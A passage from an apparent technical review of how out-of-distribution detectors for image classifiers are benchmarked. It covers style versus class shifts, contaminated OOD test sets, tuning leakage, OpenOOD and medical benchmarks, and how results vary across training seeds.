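| Mixed test | both, in separate groups | the standard training set | ID | ID |

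### Separating class from style

In *Generalized ODIN*, Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) tested changes of class and style separately within one dataset, DomainNet, which has 345 classes of objects in several styles, including photographs, sketches and very rough "quick drawings". They trained a network on photographs of about half the classes and treated every other combination of class and style as OOD. The table gives AUROC in percent, averaged over three runs. The versions of ODIN and the Mahalanobis distance used here need no OOD images for tuning.

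| OOD images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, new classes | 75.1 | 69.9 | 53.6 |
| Sketches, known classes | 75.5 | 80.7 | 59.5 |
| Sketches, new classes | 81.8 | 85.7 | 60.4 |
| Quick drawings, known classes | 78.8 | 96.4 | 67.4 |
| Quick drawings, new classes | 80.5 | 96.9 | 66.1 |

ODIN mostly reacts to the style of the images. It scores almost as well on quick drawings of known classes as it does in the last row, and it falls behind MSP on photographs of new classes. A test with only the last row would make ODIN look like an excellent detector of new classes, far ahead of MSP. In a mixed test, where the detector should accept drawings of known classes, ODIN's 96.4% on those drawings would count against it.

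Hsu and colleagues conclude that new classes alone are the hardest to detect, a new style is easier, and the two together are easiest. Techapanurak and Okatani report that this order doesn't hold in their experiments in *Practical Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods for Image Classification* (2021). They argue that difficulty depends on how close the new classes and domains are to the old ones. That seems right, since sketches are much closer to photographs than quick drawings are.

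### Should a new domain raise an alarm?

Researchers can check the training set to see whether a class is new, but they have to test a classifier to find out whether it copes with a new domain. Guérin and colleagues' network still classified four in five mildly brightened CIFAR-10 images correctly, so a detector that flagged every such image would discard about four correct answers for each error it caught. On the brightest images most answers were wrong, and a detector that flagged none of them would let all those errors through. As in failure detection, whether an image should be flagged can also change when the network is retrained.

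In their survey, Yang, Zhou and colleagues describe the view of some researchers that a detector should identify and reject inputs with any shift, because covariate shift usually causes a large drop in accuracy. The argument is strongest when nobody has labelled images from the new domain, because then nobody knows whether the classifier still works.

Others think a detector should flag only what the model can't handle. Yang, Zhou and Liu object that treating every shift as OOD contradicts machine learning's main goal of generalising beyond the training data. Li and colleagues similarly think models should learn to handle natural shifts, such as scans from other hospitals or speech in other accents. Most detectors of new classes avoid the problem by assuming no covariate shift at test time, according to *Towards Effective Semantic OOD Detection in Unseen Domains* (2023).

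Yang, Zhou and Liu apply their view to chest X-rays, using a network trained to recognise COVID-19 from images collected in the Valencia region. X-rays from Hannover Medical School and one other source count as ID, while bone X-rays and CT scans count as near-OOD. A system that rejected all patients from other hospitals would be of little use, but the ID label assumes that the classifier works on those patients, and the benchmark can't fully check this. Its 375 X-rays from the two other sources all show infected patients, so a network that labelled every unfamiliar X-ray as infected would classify them all correctly.

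Techapanurak and Okatani test how well OOD scores predict a classifier's error rate, instead of using a yes-or-no label. They average the scores over a batch of images and train a small model to predict the error rate from that average. They first tested this on food photographs with types of corruption absent from the small model's training data. With a pretrained classifier, predictions from MSP were off by 6.4 percentage points on average, and those from Mahalanobis distance by 15.6. They explain that Mahalanobis distance can flag inputs as anomalies even when the classifier gets them right.

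MSP did worse under a real change of domain. Techapanurak and Okatani trained classifiers on product pictures from Amazon and tested them on webcam and SLR-camera photographs of the same 31 kinds of object. MSP's predictions were off by 10.6 points with a pretrained classifier and 12.1 points without pretraining. Those from Mahalanobis distance were off by 7.9 points with pretraining and 18.8 without it. Techapanurak and Okatani consider the 7.9-point figure a coincidence, because the distance was only loosely related to the error rate.

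Guérin and colleagues recommend grading detectors on whether they catch the classifier's errors, which requires labelled images from the new domain. A test on a held-out domain should at least report the classifier's accuracy there beside the detector's AUROC, so that readers can tell whether the detector's warnings were useful. A single OOD label is still little help in deciding what to do next. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) points out that risks and remedies differ even among covariate shifts. Noise, for instance, might need only denoising.

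### Known classes among the OOD images

The labels can also be plainly wrong. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*) inspected 400 random images from each of the usual OOD test sets for ImageNet. After excluding unclear cases, they found objects from ImageNet's 1,000 classes in 59.5% of the Places images, 57.0% of Species (a collection of animals, plants and fungi), 41.6% of SSB-hard and 25.6% of Textures. The share was 4.9% in OpenImage-O and 2.5% in the iNaturalist plants. Some categories overlap by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet. In other cases the ImageNet object is incidental, like the zebra in a picture labelled "striped".

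This fault usually makes a good detector look worse than it is. Suppose a share c of the OOD set shows known classes. A detector that recognises all the truly new images, and treats the rest like ordinary ID images, gets

AUROC = 1 − c/2

and accepts 0.95c of the supposed OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. For Places, that is an AUROC of 70% and an FPR95 of 57%, although the detector makes no real mistake on new classes.

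Contamination also penalises better classifiers. In one picture with oranges behind a flying fox, a strong transformer network recognised the oranges and gave a high MSP, which counted as an error. A weaker ResNet-50 had low confidence in every class, which counted as correct. A low FPR95 on such a set can also hide wrong rejections. Rozumnyi and colleagues report a detector that accepts only 25.3% of the Places images. If well over half of the images contain a known class, the detector must be rejecting more than half of the images that do.

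To fix this problem, Bitterwolf and colleagues built NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They chose 64 classes, mostly from Species, and inspected every image themselves. They displayed each image beside the five ImageNet classes that a classifier ranked most likely, as a reminder of what to look for. They removed doubtful cases and any image in which an object from an ImageNet class was even partly visible, which left 5,879 images.

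They also cleaned their samples of the older sets. With one transformer, this cut the share of Species images accepted as in-distribution by 25.6 percentage points for MSP and 33.2 for Mahalanobis distance, so contamination had hidden part of the difference between the two detectors. The remaining errors on NINCO are real detection failures. The best combination of network and detector accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, which networks often mistake for sea lions, and 84% of donuts, which they mistake for bagels. A network trained with the larger label set ImageNet-21K named 92% of the seals correctly, so it is possible to tell them apart from sea lions.

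ViM and both versions of Mahalanobis distance did well with many networks on the natural photographs in NINCO. But each method failed several tests on simpler synthetic images, such as plain black or white ones, with at least 21 of 26 networks.

### Shortcuts in how the pictures were made

Even when a test set contains only new classes, a detector can separate it from the training data by its source or processing. Hsu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-100 network on LSUN scenes that were either cropped to a small patch or shrunk to the same size. Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 81.2% on the cropped images and 96.6% on the shrunken ones, while MSP stayed at about 78% on both. A patch shows less of the scene, so content may explain some of the difference, but a score that changes by 15 points depending on whether images are cropped or shrunk is weak evidence of how well a method detects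 new classes.

NINCO draws most of its images from outside ImageNet, so it may contain hidden shortcuts of this kind. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore built ImageNet-OOD from ImageNet-21K, whose images were collected in the same way as those of the 1,000-class version. They removed the 1,000 known classes and all broader and narrower terms, including "frozen dessert", because ice cream is a known class. They also removed all living things, because the label hierarchy is unreliable for them and, for example, doesn't list cattle as herbivores. After excluding classes that a network might treat as variants of known ones, they spent 20 hours selecting classes by eye and six more checking for mislabelled images. ImageNet-OOD has 31,807 images in 637 classes.

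The table shows AUROC in percent, averaged over 13 convolutional networks. The ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns of results and ImageNet-R images in the last. ImageNet-R shows known classes as paintings, cartoons and other renderings.

| Score | OpenImage-O | ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
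| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, ASH beats MSP by 5.5 points and ViM beats it by 4.3, but on ImageNet-OOD the best of all nine scores tested leads MSP by less than one point. All the values in the last column are below 50%, so every detector tended to rate renderings of known classes as more likely to be out-of-distribution than photographs of new classes, though MSP made this mistake least often.

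The lost gains alone don't prove that the detectors used shortcuts, because the two OOD sets also contain different classes. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky therefore compared groups of images from ImageNet-R and ImageNet-OOD that were equally far from the nearest ImageNet photograph, as measured by a separate network. Energy, ViM and ReAct still detected the ImageNet-R images better. They also tested five networks with random weights, which have learned no classes and should give an AUROC of about 50% on any dataset. The AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was near 50%, but the detectors flagged blurred images more often than chance and noisy ones less often. Some of the response to covariate shift therefore comes from image statistics and doesn't depend on learning.

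They also found that the maximum logit and MSP ranked the new-class images almost identically. The maximum logit's small gain came from scoring misclassified ID images as more familiar than MSP did. This raises AUROC for new classes but makes errors harder to detect, and when errors counted as positives, MSP led by 2.8 points.

### Fi-ImageNet-1k

ImageNet-OOD contains no animals or plants, and its pictures come from outside ImageNet's 1,000-class collection. Rozumnyi and colleagues avoided both limits by looking for new classes in that collection's validation set. An earlier project, ReImageNet, had relabelled all 50,000 validation images and left 2,597 without a class, mostly because its annotators were uncertain.

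Two annotators independently judged each of these images. They had a description from the language model GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label and two lists of similar or easily confused ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed. An image counted as OOD only if all agreed on a specific class outside ImageNet. One example is a Denison barb, a freshwater fish originally labeled as an electric ray.

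They accepted 655 images as OOD, found a known class in 962 and left out 980 as ambiguous. A single check can be unreliable. ReImageNet's annotators had said that 474 of the images showed no ImageNet class, but the new team confirmed only 205 and found a known class in 197.

The network EVA02-L, with the best of 21 detectors for each set, accepted 16.9% of the OOD images in NINCO, 18.8% in ImageNet-OOD and 65.0% in Fi-ImageNet-1k. AUROC was about 96% on the first two sets and 84.2% on Fi-ImageNet-1k. Fi-ImageNet-1k has only 655 images, but the standard error of the 65.0% is still only about 1.9 points, far too small to explain the gap.

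The networks were much harder to rank on Fi-ImageNet-1k than on the other sets. Across the eight networks, the average share of OOD images accepted ranged from 64.4% to 80.2%, compared with 21.2% to 57.1% on the other sets. EVA02-L clearly led on the other sets, but here it was within sampling error of DINOv3-7B. The order of detectors also depended on the metric. On EVA02-L, energy accepted fewer OOD images than MSP (67.2% against 70.5%) but had a lower AUROC (68.9% against 74.4%).

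These results probably overstate how often detectors would fail in ordinary use. The images are especially hard because each was selected after people had mistaken it for a known class, and more than half show a close relative of the original label, such as another breed or species. It is also debatable whether these 655 images are OOD. They are OOD in that none of the 1,000 labels is correct, but validation images come from the same collection process as the training images. That makes them ID by the distributional definition, and other ImageNet benchmarks count them as ID.

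### Tuning and training on the test's outliers

Tuning on images from the OOD test set, as in the original ODIN, can also raise a detector's score. With CIFAR-10 as ID, the tuned version accepted 7.6% of shrunken TinyImageNet images as ID, while Hsu and colleagues' version, which uses only ID images to choose the size of the pixel changes, accepted 48.1%. But not all of that difference is due to tuning. The tuned figures come from Lee and colleagues' experiments, and with CIFAR-100 as ID, the version without OOD tuning had the higher AUROC on the same images, 91.1% against 85.2%, even though tuning on the test set should not make a detector worse.

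Outlier exposure raises the same problem when the outliers share classes with the test. If the outliers include donuts and the test treats donuts as a new class, the network has already seen that class in training. Researchers therefore need to remove both the ID classes and the test's OOD classes from the outliers.

Pretraining can also expose a model to held-out classes. Techapanurak and Okatani held out five dog breeds but started from a network pretrained on ImageNet, which has 118 breeds, including some of the held-out ones. They kept the overlap deliberately because it happens in practice. Pretraining raised MSP's AUROC from 61.1% to 88.7%. In a similar test on food, they removed the eight dishes that ImageNet contains, and pretraining raised AUROC only from 82.5% to 84.6%. The dog dataset is much smaller, so pretraining would probably have helped more there even without the overlap.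 Bitterwolf and colleagues looked for such an effect on NINCO and found no substantial advantage on classes that had appeared in pretraining.

Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much it helps to know the test classes. They used eight networks that match images to text, and scored each image by how its total similarity was split between the 1,000 known names and a list of other names. On average, the networks accepted 74.6% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images with a list of 5,000 general words, 58.6% with about 19,600 names that GPT-5.4 proposed as close relatives of the known classes, and 13.8% with the 522 correct names.

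## Benchmark comparisons across kinds of shift

Researchers who introduce a new score also choose the datasets for its first test. In the first OpenOOD paper, Yang and colleagues complain that some papers report results only on datasets where the new method does well. They add that detectors had already passed 99% on some popular tests, where a further gain of 0.2 points means little. In larger comparisons, the organisers rather than the inventors choose the OOD datasets, and they run many scores on the same networks and data.

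### Sixteen pairs of datasets

Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *No True State-of-the-Art?*. They trained ResNet-34 networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested them on seven OOD datasets. Excluding pairs with overlapping classes left 16 pairs of training and OOD datasets. They did not tune any score on OOD images. They then repeated the experiments with 10% of the training images. The table counts the pairs on which one score had the higher AUROC.

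| Comparison | All training images | 10% of them |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats MSP | 14 of 16 | 7 of 16 |
| Mahalanobis beats ODIN | 12 of 16 | 3 of 16 |

No score won on all 16 pairs, but that is a strict standard, and Mahalanobis distance came close to meeting it with the full training sets. The reversal in the last row is more troubling. Tajwar and colleagues attribute it to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate. Results from their own detector, which uses the average squared distance to a set of stored training images and no covariance matrix, support this explanation. The detector beat Mahalanobis distance on 10 pairs with the small training sets but on only 4 with the full ones. Tuning ODIN and Mahalanobis distance on OOD images didn't remove the reversal.

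They also built two toy 2D datasets to show that neither family of scores is better in principle. In one, the OOD points lie far from the training points and far from the class boundary, so a linear classifier is most confident about them. MSP gets an AUROC of 0%, and the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. In the other, the OOD points lie near the boundary, next to a few stray training points. MSP gets 100%, and the distance gets 32.5%.

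### OpenOOD v1.5

Zhang and colleagues reviewed the test settings of more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of datasets. OpenOOD v1.5 defines four benchmarks, which use CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet-200 and the full ImageNet-1K as in-distribution (ID) data. It covers nearly 40 methods on ImageNet-1K, including those that change how the model is trained.

The benchmark also supplies separate OOD images for tuning, with classes that don't occur in the OOD test sets. For the CIFAR benchmarks these are 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 classes, and for ImageNet they are 1,763 images from OpenImage-O. This is much stricter than tuning on the test data. But some test images also come from TinyImageNet and OpenImage-O, so a setting that suits the look of those collections still has an advantage.

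For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, each OpenOOD v1.5 figure is the mean of three training runs of a ResNet-18. The first OpenOOD used one run. On ImageNet-1K, v1.5 still uses one network per method, which for post-hoc scores is a publicly available ResNet-50. The table gives AUROC in percent, with the standard deviation over the three runs where available.

| Score | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet-200 near | ImageNet-200 far | ImageNet-1K near | ImageNet-1K far |
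|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 88.0 ± 0.3 | 90.7 ± 0.4 | 83.3 ± 0.1 | 90.1 ± 0.1 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 ± 0.5 | 91.2 ± 0.9 | 82.5 ± 0.1 | 90.9 ± 0.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 ± 2.4 | 89.7 ± 1.4 | 61.9 ± 0.5 | 74.7 ± 0.3 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 89.8 ± 0.3 | 92.2 ± 0.2 | 82.6 ± 0.3 | 88.1 ± 0.3 | 77.0 | 86.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 ± 0.2 | 93.0 ± 0.1 | 81.6 ± 0.2 | 93.2 ± 0.2 | 71.1 | 90.2 |
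| ViM | 88.7 ± 0.3 | 93.5 ± 0.2 | 78.7 ± 0.2 | 91.3 ± 0.2 | 72.1 | 92.7 |
| ReAct | 87.1 ± 0.6 | 90.4 ± 1.4 | 81.9 ± 1.0 | 92.3 ± 0.6 | 77.4 | 93.7 |
| ASH | 75.3 ± 1.0 | 78.5 ± 2.6 | 82.4 ± 0.2 | 93.9 ± 0.3 | 78.2 | 95.7 |

No score is best on every benchmark. ASH has the best results on ImageNet-1K and the worst in the table on CIFAR-10, where it trails MSP by about 12 points. The nearest-neighbour score leads on near-OOD data for CIFAR-10 but trails MSP by 5 points on ImageNet-1K. Mahalanobis distance outperformed MSP on 14 of 16 pairs in 2021 but does worse than MSP in all six columns and on both CIFAR-100 groups. The two studies used different networks and different OOD sets, and Tajwar and colleagues also perturbed the images before measuring the distance. Any of these differences could explain the change.

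The two ImageNet benchmarks use the same OOD datasets and differ only in the training classes and the network. On near-OOD data, ASH is 1 point behind MSP with 200 classes and 2 points ahead with 1,000.

The newer scores have improved far-OOD detection much more than near-OOD detection. On ImageNet-1K, the best post-hoc score beats MSP by 10.5 points on far-OOD data and by 2.2 on near-OOD data. On ImageNet-200, the only post-hoc score that beats MSP on near-OOD data is MSP with a tuned temperature, which gains 0.4 points. Zhang and colleagues suggest that researchers had mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD sets. Far-OOD data is not always easier to detect, however. On CIFAR-100, MSP reaches 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group.

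Methods that change the training also do well on some benchmarks but not others. LogitNorm, which limits the effect of logit size on the loss, reaches an AUROC of 92.3% on near-OOD data and 96.7% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, well above any post-hoc method. On near-OOD data for ImageNet-1K, it gets 74.6%, below plain MSP. Outlier exposure gets 88.3% on near-OOD data for CIFAR-100, where the best post-hoc method gets about 81%. Its training outliers resemble TinyImageNet, which makes up half of that test. On far-OOD data, which the outliers don't resemble, it gets 81.4%, less than the 82.9% that relative Mahalanobis distance gets without any outliers.

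How well a detection method works also depends on the architecture. On ImageNet-1K, Zhang and colleagues also tested two transformers, ViT and Swin, which classify ordinary images about 5 points more accurately than the ResNet-50 but showed no clear gain in OOD detection. ASH and ReAct, the two best methods on the ResNet, did much worse on the transformers, whereas relative Mahalanobis distance worked far better on them. Pretraining had a more consistent effect. With a ViT of the same size, features from DINOv2, a model trained on a large image collection without labels, outperformed those from ordinary supervised training in every OOD test.

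### When shifted images of known classes count as ID

OpenOOD v1.5 also includes the mixed test described earlier, called "full-spectrum" detection. This test keeps the same OOD images but adds images of known classes to the ID test set that are corrupted (ImageNet-C), in other styles (ImageNet-R) or newly collected (ImageNet-V2). On ImageNet-1K, most methods lose more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC. The table gives the figures for three scores, including SHE, which measures how similar an image's features are to the average features of the predicted class.

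| Score | Near, standard | Near, full-spectrum | Far, standard | Far, full-spectrum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.0 | 60.8 | 85.2 | 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 | 62.7 | 90.3 | 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 | 61.2 | 90.9 | 83.0 |

MSP ranks first on near-OOD data in the standard test but last of the three in the full-spectrum test. MOS, a training method that arranges the classes in a two-level hierarchy, drops the least, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

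A little algebra shows where the points go. AUROC is an average over pairs, so with two groups of ID images it splits into two parts. If w is the share of ordinary images among the ID test images, then

AUROC_full = w · A_ordinary + (1 − w) · A_shifted

where A_ordinary is the probability that an OOD image outscores an ordinary ID image, and A_shifted is the probability that it outscores a shifted one. The loss compared with the standard test is therefore

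(1 − w) · (A_ordinary − A_shifted)

A score that is sensitive to style gives shifted images higher values than ordinary ones. Fewer OOD images then score above the shifted images, so A_shifted falls below A_ordinary and the score loses points, however well it recognises new classes. It avoids this loss only if it treats shifted and ordinary images of known classes alike.

The ImageNet-1K test has 45,000 ordinary images and about 50,000 shifted ones, so w is 0.47. The table implies that A_shifted on near-OOD data is about 47% for MSP and 50% for SHE. Neither method can distinguish a drawing or corrupted photograph of a known class from a photograph of a new class. ASH starts from 78.2% and would lose about 15 points if its A_shifted were no higher. The earlier test of ImageNet-OOD against ImageNet-R gives little reason to expect better.

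*OpenMIBOOD* directly measures how scores react to style, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as ID and the shifted images as the positive class. ViM reaches an AUROC of 88.0% on ImageNet-R, which includes cartoons of known classes, and 72.1% on photographs of new classes. ASH reaches 84.2% and 79.6%. Both scores therefore detect the change in style better than they detect new classes. The newly collected photographs in ImageNet-V2 hardly affect any score, with AUROCs of 50% to 59%.

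Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection*, found the same overlap when they plotted energy scores, even after they switched to CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Training on more varied images helps some scores. AugMix, which mixes several distorted copies of each training image, raised SHE's full-spectrum near-OOD AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7%, but MSP's only from 60.8% to 63.1%.

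For a user who cares about classification errors, much of the apparent loss comes from useful warnings, although Zhang and colleagues regard it as a failure. The classifier's accuracy drops from 76.2% on the standard ID images to 54.4% on the full-spectrum ones, which implies about 35% on the shifted images alone. When a detector flags a shifted image, the classifier's answer is therefore wrong about two times in three.

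### Scanners, tissues and surgical smoke

OpenMIBOOD argues that medical training data are often too scarce for a model to generalise well, so a detector should flag covariate shift, such as images from a new scanner. Flagging these images raises a detector's score on this benchmark but lowers it in the full-spectrum test.

The benchmark tests 24 post-hoc methods on three classifiers. The first sorts small crops of stained tumour tissue into dividing cells, lookalikes and other tissue. Its covariate-shifted set comes from other scanners, and its near-OOD sets show other cancer types, some from dogs. The second recognises instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, with smoke as the covariate shift and other operations or instruments as near-OOD data. The third separates brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people. Its covariate shifts are a different scanner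 and a different type of MRI, and its near-OOD sets include strokes, tumours and CT scans.

The table gives AUROC in percent. The last column holds results from the same paper on ImageNet-1K, for comparison.

| Score | Tissue, other scanners | Tissue, near | Surgery, smoke | Surgery, near | Brain, other scans | Brain, near | ImageNet-1K, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 99.2 | 91.8 | 65.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 | 54.5 |
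| ViM | 59.7 | 62.7 | 72.4 | 81.1 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 72.1 |
| Mahalanobis, last features | 58.6 | 63.2 | 56.0 | 76.5 | 96.3 | 96.2 | 55.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 58.0 | 61.6 | 34.1 | 55.4 | 98.8 | 97.7 | 71.1 |
| ASH | 53.9 | 56.0 | 46.0 | 40.2 | 70.7 | 76.5 | 79.6 |
| MSP | 53.4 | 55.9 | 32.0 | 50.2 | 37.0 | 53.5 | 76.0 |
| Energy | 54.5 | 56.9 | 32.0 | 40.2 | 33.9 | 49.4 | 76.4 |

Detector rankings on natural images don't hold on medical images. The five best methods on the medical near-OOD sets are all among the six worst on ImageNet-1K. Across all 24 methods, the rank correlation between the two sets of results is −0.47, so choosing a detector by its ImageNet rank would generally have given worse results than choosing at random.

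The winning method, the all-layer version of Mahalanobis distance, uses the early layers of the network, which respond to colours and edges. On the tissue images, it scores at least 98.9% on every near-OOD set that comes from different equipment or staining, but 71.5% and 73.8% on the two cancer types photographed with the original scanner in the original laboratory. *OpenMIBOOD* attributes the method's success largely to covariate shift. Tuning probably helped as well, because the method fits its layer weights to validation images that include OOD examples from the same near-OOD datasets as the test images.

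MSP fails on the surgical videos because the classifier is more confident on out-of-distribution frames than on ordinary ones. When it predicted "grasper", its average softmax probability was 79% on ordinary frames and 94% on frames of robotic surgery on pigs, which show instruments absent from its training data. Many of those instruments have features close to the grasper's, so the classifier seems to assign instruments to that class when they fit no other.

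The results on smoke are harder to interpret. An AUROC of 32% means that MSP usually scores smoky frames as more familiar than clear ones, which is odd. But the ordinary test frames all come from one video that was not used in training, whereas the smoky frames come from five videos, four of which also supplied training frames. The network may be more confident on operations it was trained on. If so, the AUROC partly reflects the difference between patients, which lowers it.

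The brain classifier has only two classes, so MSP, MSP with a tuned temperature and a generalised entropy score rank its images identically and get the same AUROC on every brain dataset. OpenMIBOOD suggests that feature-based scores do better on medical data because the images vary less and there are few classes, but it doesn't test this. Feature-based scores don't always do better on medical data, since MSP beat distance-based scores in MARVEL.

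All these figures come from one training run per classifier, with the seed set to 0, and from small ID test sets of 251 tissue crops, 427 surgical frames and 181 brain scans. By Hanley and McNeil's formula, an AUROC of 56% on the tissue data has a standard error of at least 1.7 points. The true standard error is probably larger, since the crops come from only five slides. The gap between feature-based scores and MSP on brain scans is far too wide to be due to chance, but the differences among MSP, ASH and energy on tissue are too small to rank them.

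### Faces in four styles

Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Face4FairShifts*, collected 100,000 images of faces from four domains (photographs, art, cartoons and sketches). In one test, they trained on three domains, with age groups as classes, and treated the fourth as OOD. They held out each domain in turn and averaged the results over three runs.

The five detectors had similar AUROCs. DDU, which fits a density to the features, scored highest at 66.3%, followed by MSP at 66.0%, energy at 65.5%, entropy at 64.8% and a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, at 64.3%. MSP and energy swapped ranks when the metric was AUPRC. These results are poor, given how easily people can tell a sketch from a photograph. One possible reason is that the network had learned to predict age from photographs, paintings and cartoons, so it may well treat a sketch as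 one more style. MSP did better on sketches in the DomainNet test, where the network had trained only on photographs.

Lin and colleagues report results for five detectors that are about equally weak on this shift. They describe performance on their dataset as stable because the results are so close together, but the spread across methods doesn't measure how much any one detector's results would change after retraining.

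### How far to trust a small lead

Large gaps in these comparisons reflect real differences between methods. ASH performs badly on the CIFAR-10 networks of OpenOOD v1.5, and MSP fails to detect the CT scans. Most published improvements are much smaller, often a point or two, and several results above show that a difference of that size can easily appear or vanish.

Differences in software and settings alone can change a method's reported AUROC. OpenOOD v1.5 and OpenMIBOOD report identical AUROCs for MSP on ImageNet-1K (76.02% on near-OOD data and 85.23% on far-OOD data), so they almost certainly used the same trained network. Yet on near-OOD data, ASH gets 78.2% in OpenOOD v1.5 and 79.6% in OpenMIBOOD, and SHE gets 73.8% and 75.8%. For RankFeat on far-OOD data, the gap is over 10 points.

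The size of one method's lead over another also depends on the training recipe. Zhang and colleagues tested MSP and ASH on seven ResNet-50s that differed in how the training images had been altered. ASH beat MSP on near-OOD data in all seven, by 1.4 to 4.7 points. This is fairly good evidence that ASH beats MSP on this architecture and these OOD sets, but ASH didn't help on the transformers.

The choice of OOD set matters just as much. The near-OOD figure for ImageNet-1K averages two datasets, and in OpenMIBOOD's results SHE beats MSP by 2.8 points on NINCO but loses to it by 3.4 on SSB-hard. A benchmark using only one of these datasets would have shown a clear winner, but which method won would have depended on the dataset. SSB-hard is also more contaminated than NINCO.

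The standard deviations in OpenOOD v1.5 give some indication of how much results vary between runs, but each is estimated from only three runs. If the results vary normally, the 95% confidence interval for a standard deviation estimated from three values runs from about half the estimate to six times the estimate. A reported ± 0.3 is thus compatible with a true standard deviation of nearly 2 points. On ImageNet-1K, where researchers most often compare new post-hoc scores, no standard deviation is reported, so a lead of one or two points could be specific to the particular ResNet-50 tested.

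## Retraining the same model with different seeds

The direct way to check whether a detector's lead is specific to one network is to retrain the network with another seed, refit every detector and repeat the test. Two studies from 2023 did this with up to ten networks at a time. In both, scores varied across seeds by much more than the leads that papers usually report, but the studies' results differ on which detectors are unstable.

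### Ten ResNets of nearly equal accuracy

Szyc and colleagues trained a deep ResNet with about 2,000 features on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the seed. They compared seven scores, including two versions of the *local outlier factor* (LOF), one using Euclidean distance and the other cosine distance. LOF compares how densely the training features surround an input with how densely they surround its neighbours. Each test had 10,000 ID and 10,000 OOD images, so a random detector would get an AUPRC of 50%.

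Accuracy hardly changed, with a mean of 92.7% and a standard deviation of 0.27 points. The table gives the mean, standard deviation and range (the gap between the best and worst run) over the ten runs, in percent.

| Score | SVHN, AUROC | Range | SVHN, AUPRC | CIFAR-100, AUROC | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 85.8 ± 1.1 | 3.3 | 83.8 ± 1.4 | 85.9 ± 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Maximum logit | 84.4 ± 1.5 | 4.8 | 82.9 ± 1.5 | 87.7 ± 0.4 | 1.3 |
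| Energy | 84.3 ± 1.5 | 4.8 | 82.8 ± 1.5 | 87.8 ± 0.4 | 1.3 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.8 ± 14.9 | 50.0 | 74.5 ± 13.3 | 64.3 ± 7.7 | 24.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 78.3 ± 6.3 | 23.0 | 77.1 ± 6.5 | 63.9 ± 6.8 | 21.5 |
| LOF, Euclidean | 83.0 ± 7.0 | 27.8 | 81.8 ± 7.4 | 60.2 ± 3.8 | 13.1 |
| LOF, cosine | 70.8 ± 6.3 | 22.4 | 69.6 ± 6.6 | 57.8 ± 3.4 | 9.1 |

Against SVHN, the nearest-neighbour score ranked first of the seven scores with one seed and last with another. The standard deviation of its rank was 2.0, the same as for a rank drawn uniformly at random from one to seven. AUPRC, which Szyc and colleagues report in a supplement, is no steadier, with a range of 44.5 points for nearest neighbours. Even after averaging over seeds, which score is best depends on the metric. At a true positive rate of 95%, Euclidean LOF had the highest mean true negative rate, at 38%, compared with 26% for MSP.

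The order was much more stable against CIFAR-100. Energy came first, the maximum logit second and MSP third in all ten runs, with the four feature-based scores behind them. Energy's mean lead over the maximum logit was 0.03 points, far smaller than either score's standard deviation. Energy still led every time because the two scores rise and fall together across networks. A small lead can therefore be reliable if both scores are computed on the same networks and the same one is higher on each.

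The choice of test images explains almost none of this variation. Szyc and colleagues tested a single trained network on 100 random draws of 10,000 OOD images. The standard deviation of AUROC was between 0.11 and 0.27 points, and the ranking barely changed. The draws overlapped and used the same ID images, so they slightly understate the sampling error. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives about 0.3 points for an AUROC of 77%, still far below 14.9.

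### Stopping point, data split and architecture

Szyc and colleagues also saved their networks after every epoch late in training, when accuracy was nearly flat. AUROC was steady too when one CIFAR dataset served as OOD data for the other, but with SVHN as the OOD data it fluctuated enough to change the detectors' ranking. The top-ranked detector could therefore depend on the epoch at which training stopped.

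Another experiment pooled the official training and test images and redrew the split ten times. Against SVHN, the ResNets' nearest-neighbour score had an AUROC of 86.7 ± 3.1%, with a range of 11.7 points, and an AUPRC of 85.6 ± 3.3%. MSP had an AUROC of 87.0 ± 2.0%, with a range of 7.7 points, and an AUPRC of 85.7 ± 2.4%. Four of the seven scores ranked first in at least one run.

The name "ResNet" also covers different networks, because the original design is for large photographs and programmers have adapted it to CIFAR's small images in different ways. The table compares three public versions, with AUROC against SVHN in percent and AUPRC in brackets.

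| Version | Accuracy | MSP | Maximum logit | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.5 | 89.4 (88.3) | 89.0 (88.0) | 92.5 (92.1) |
| Second | 93.6 | 85.3 (83.4) | 80.1 (77.7) | 93.6 (93.4) |
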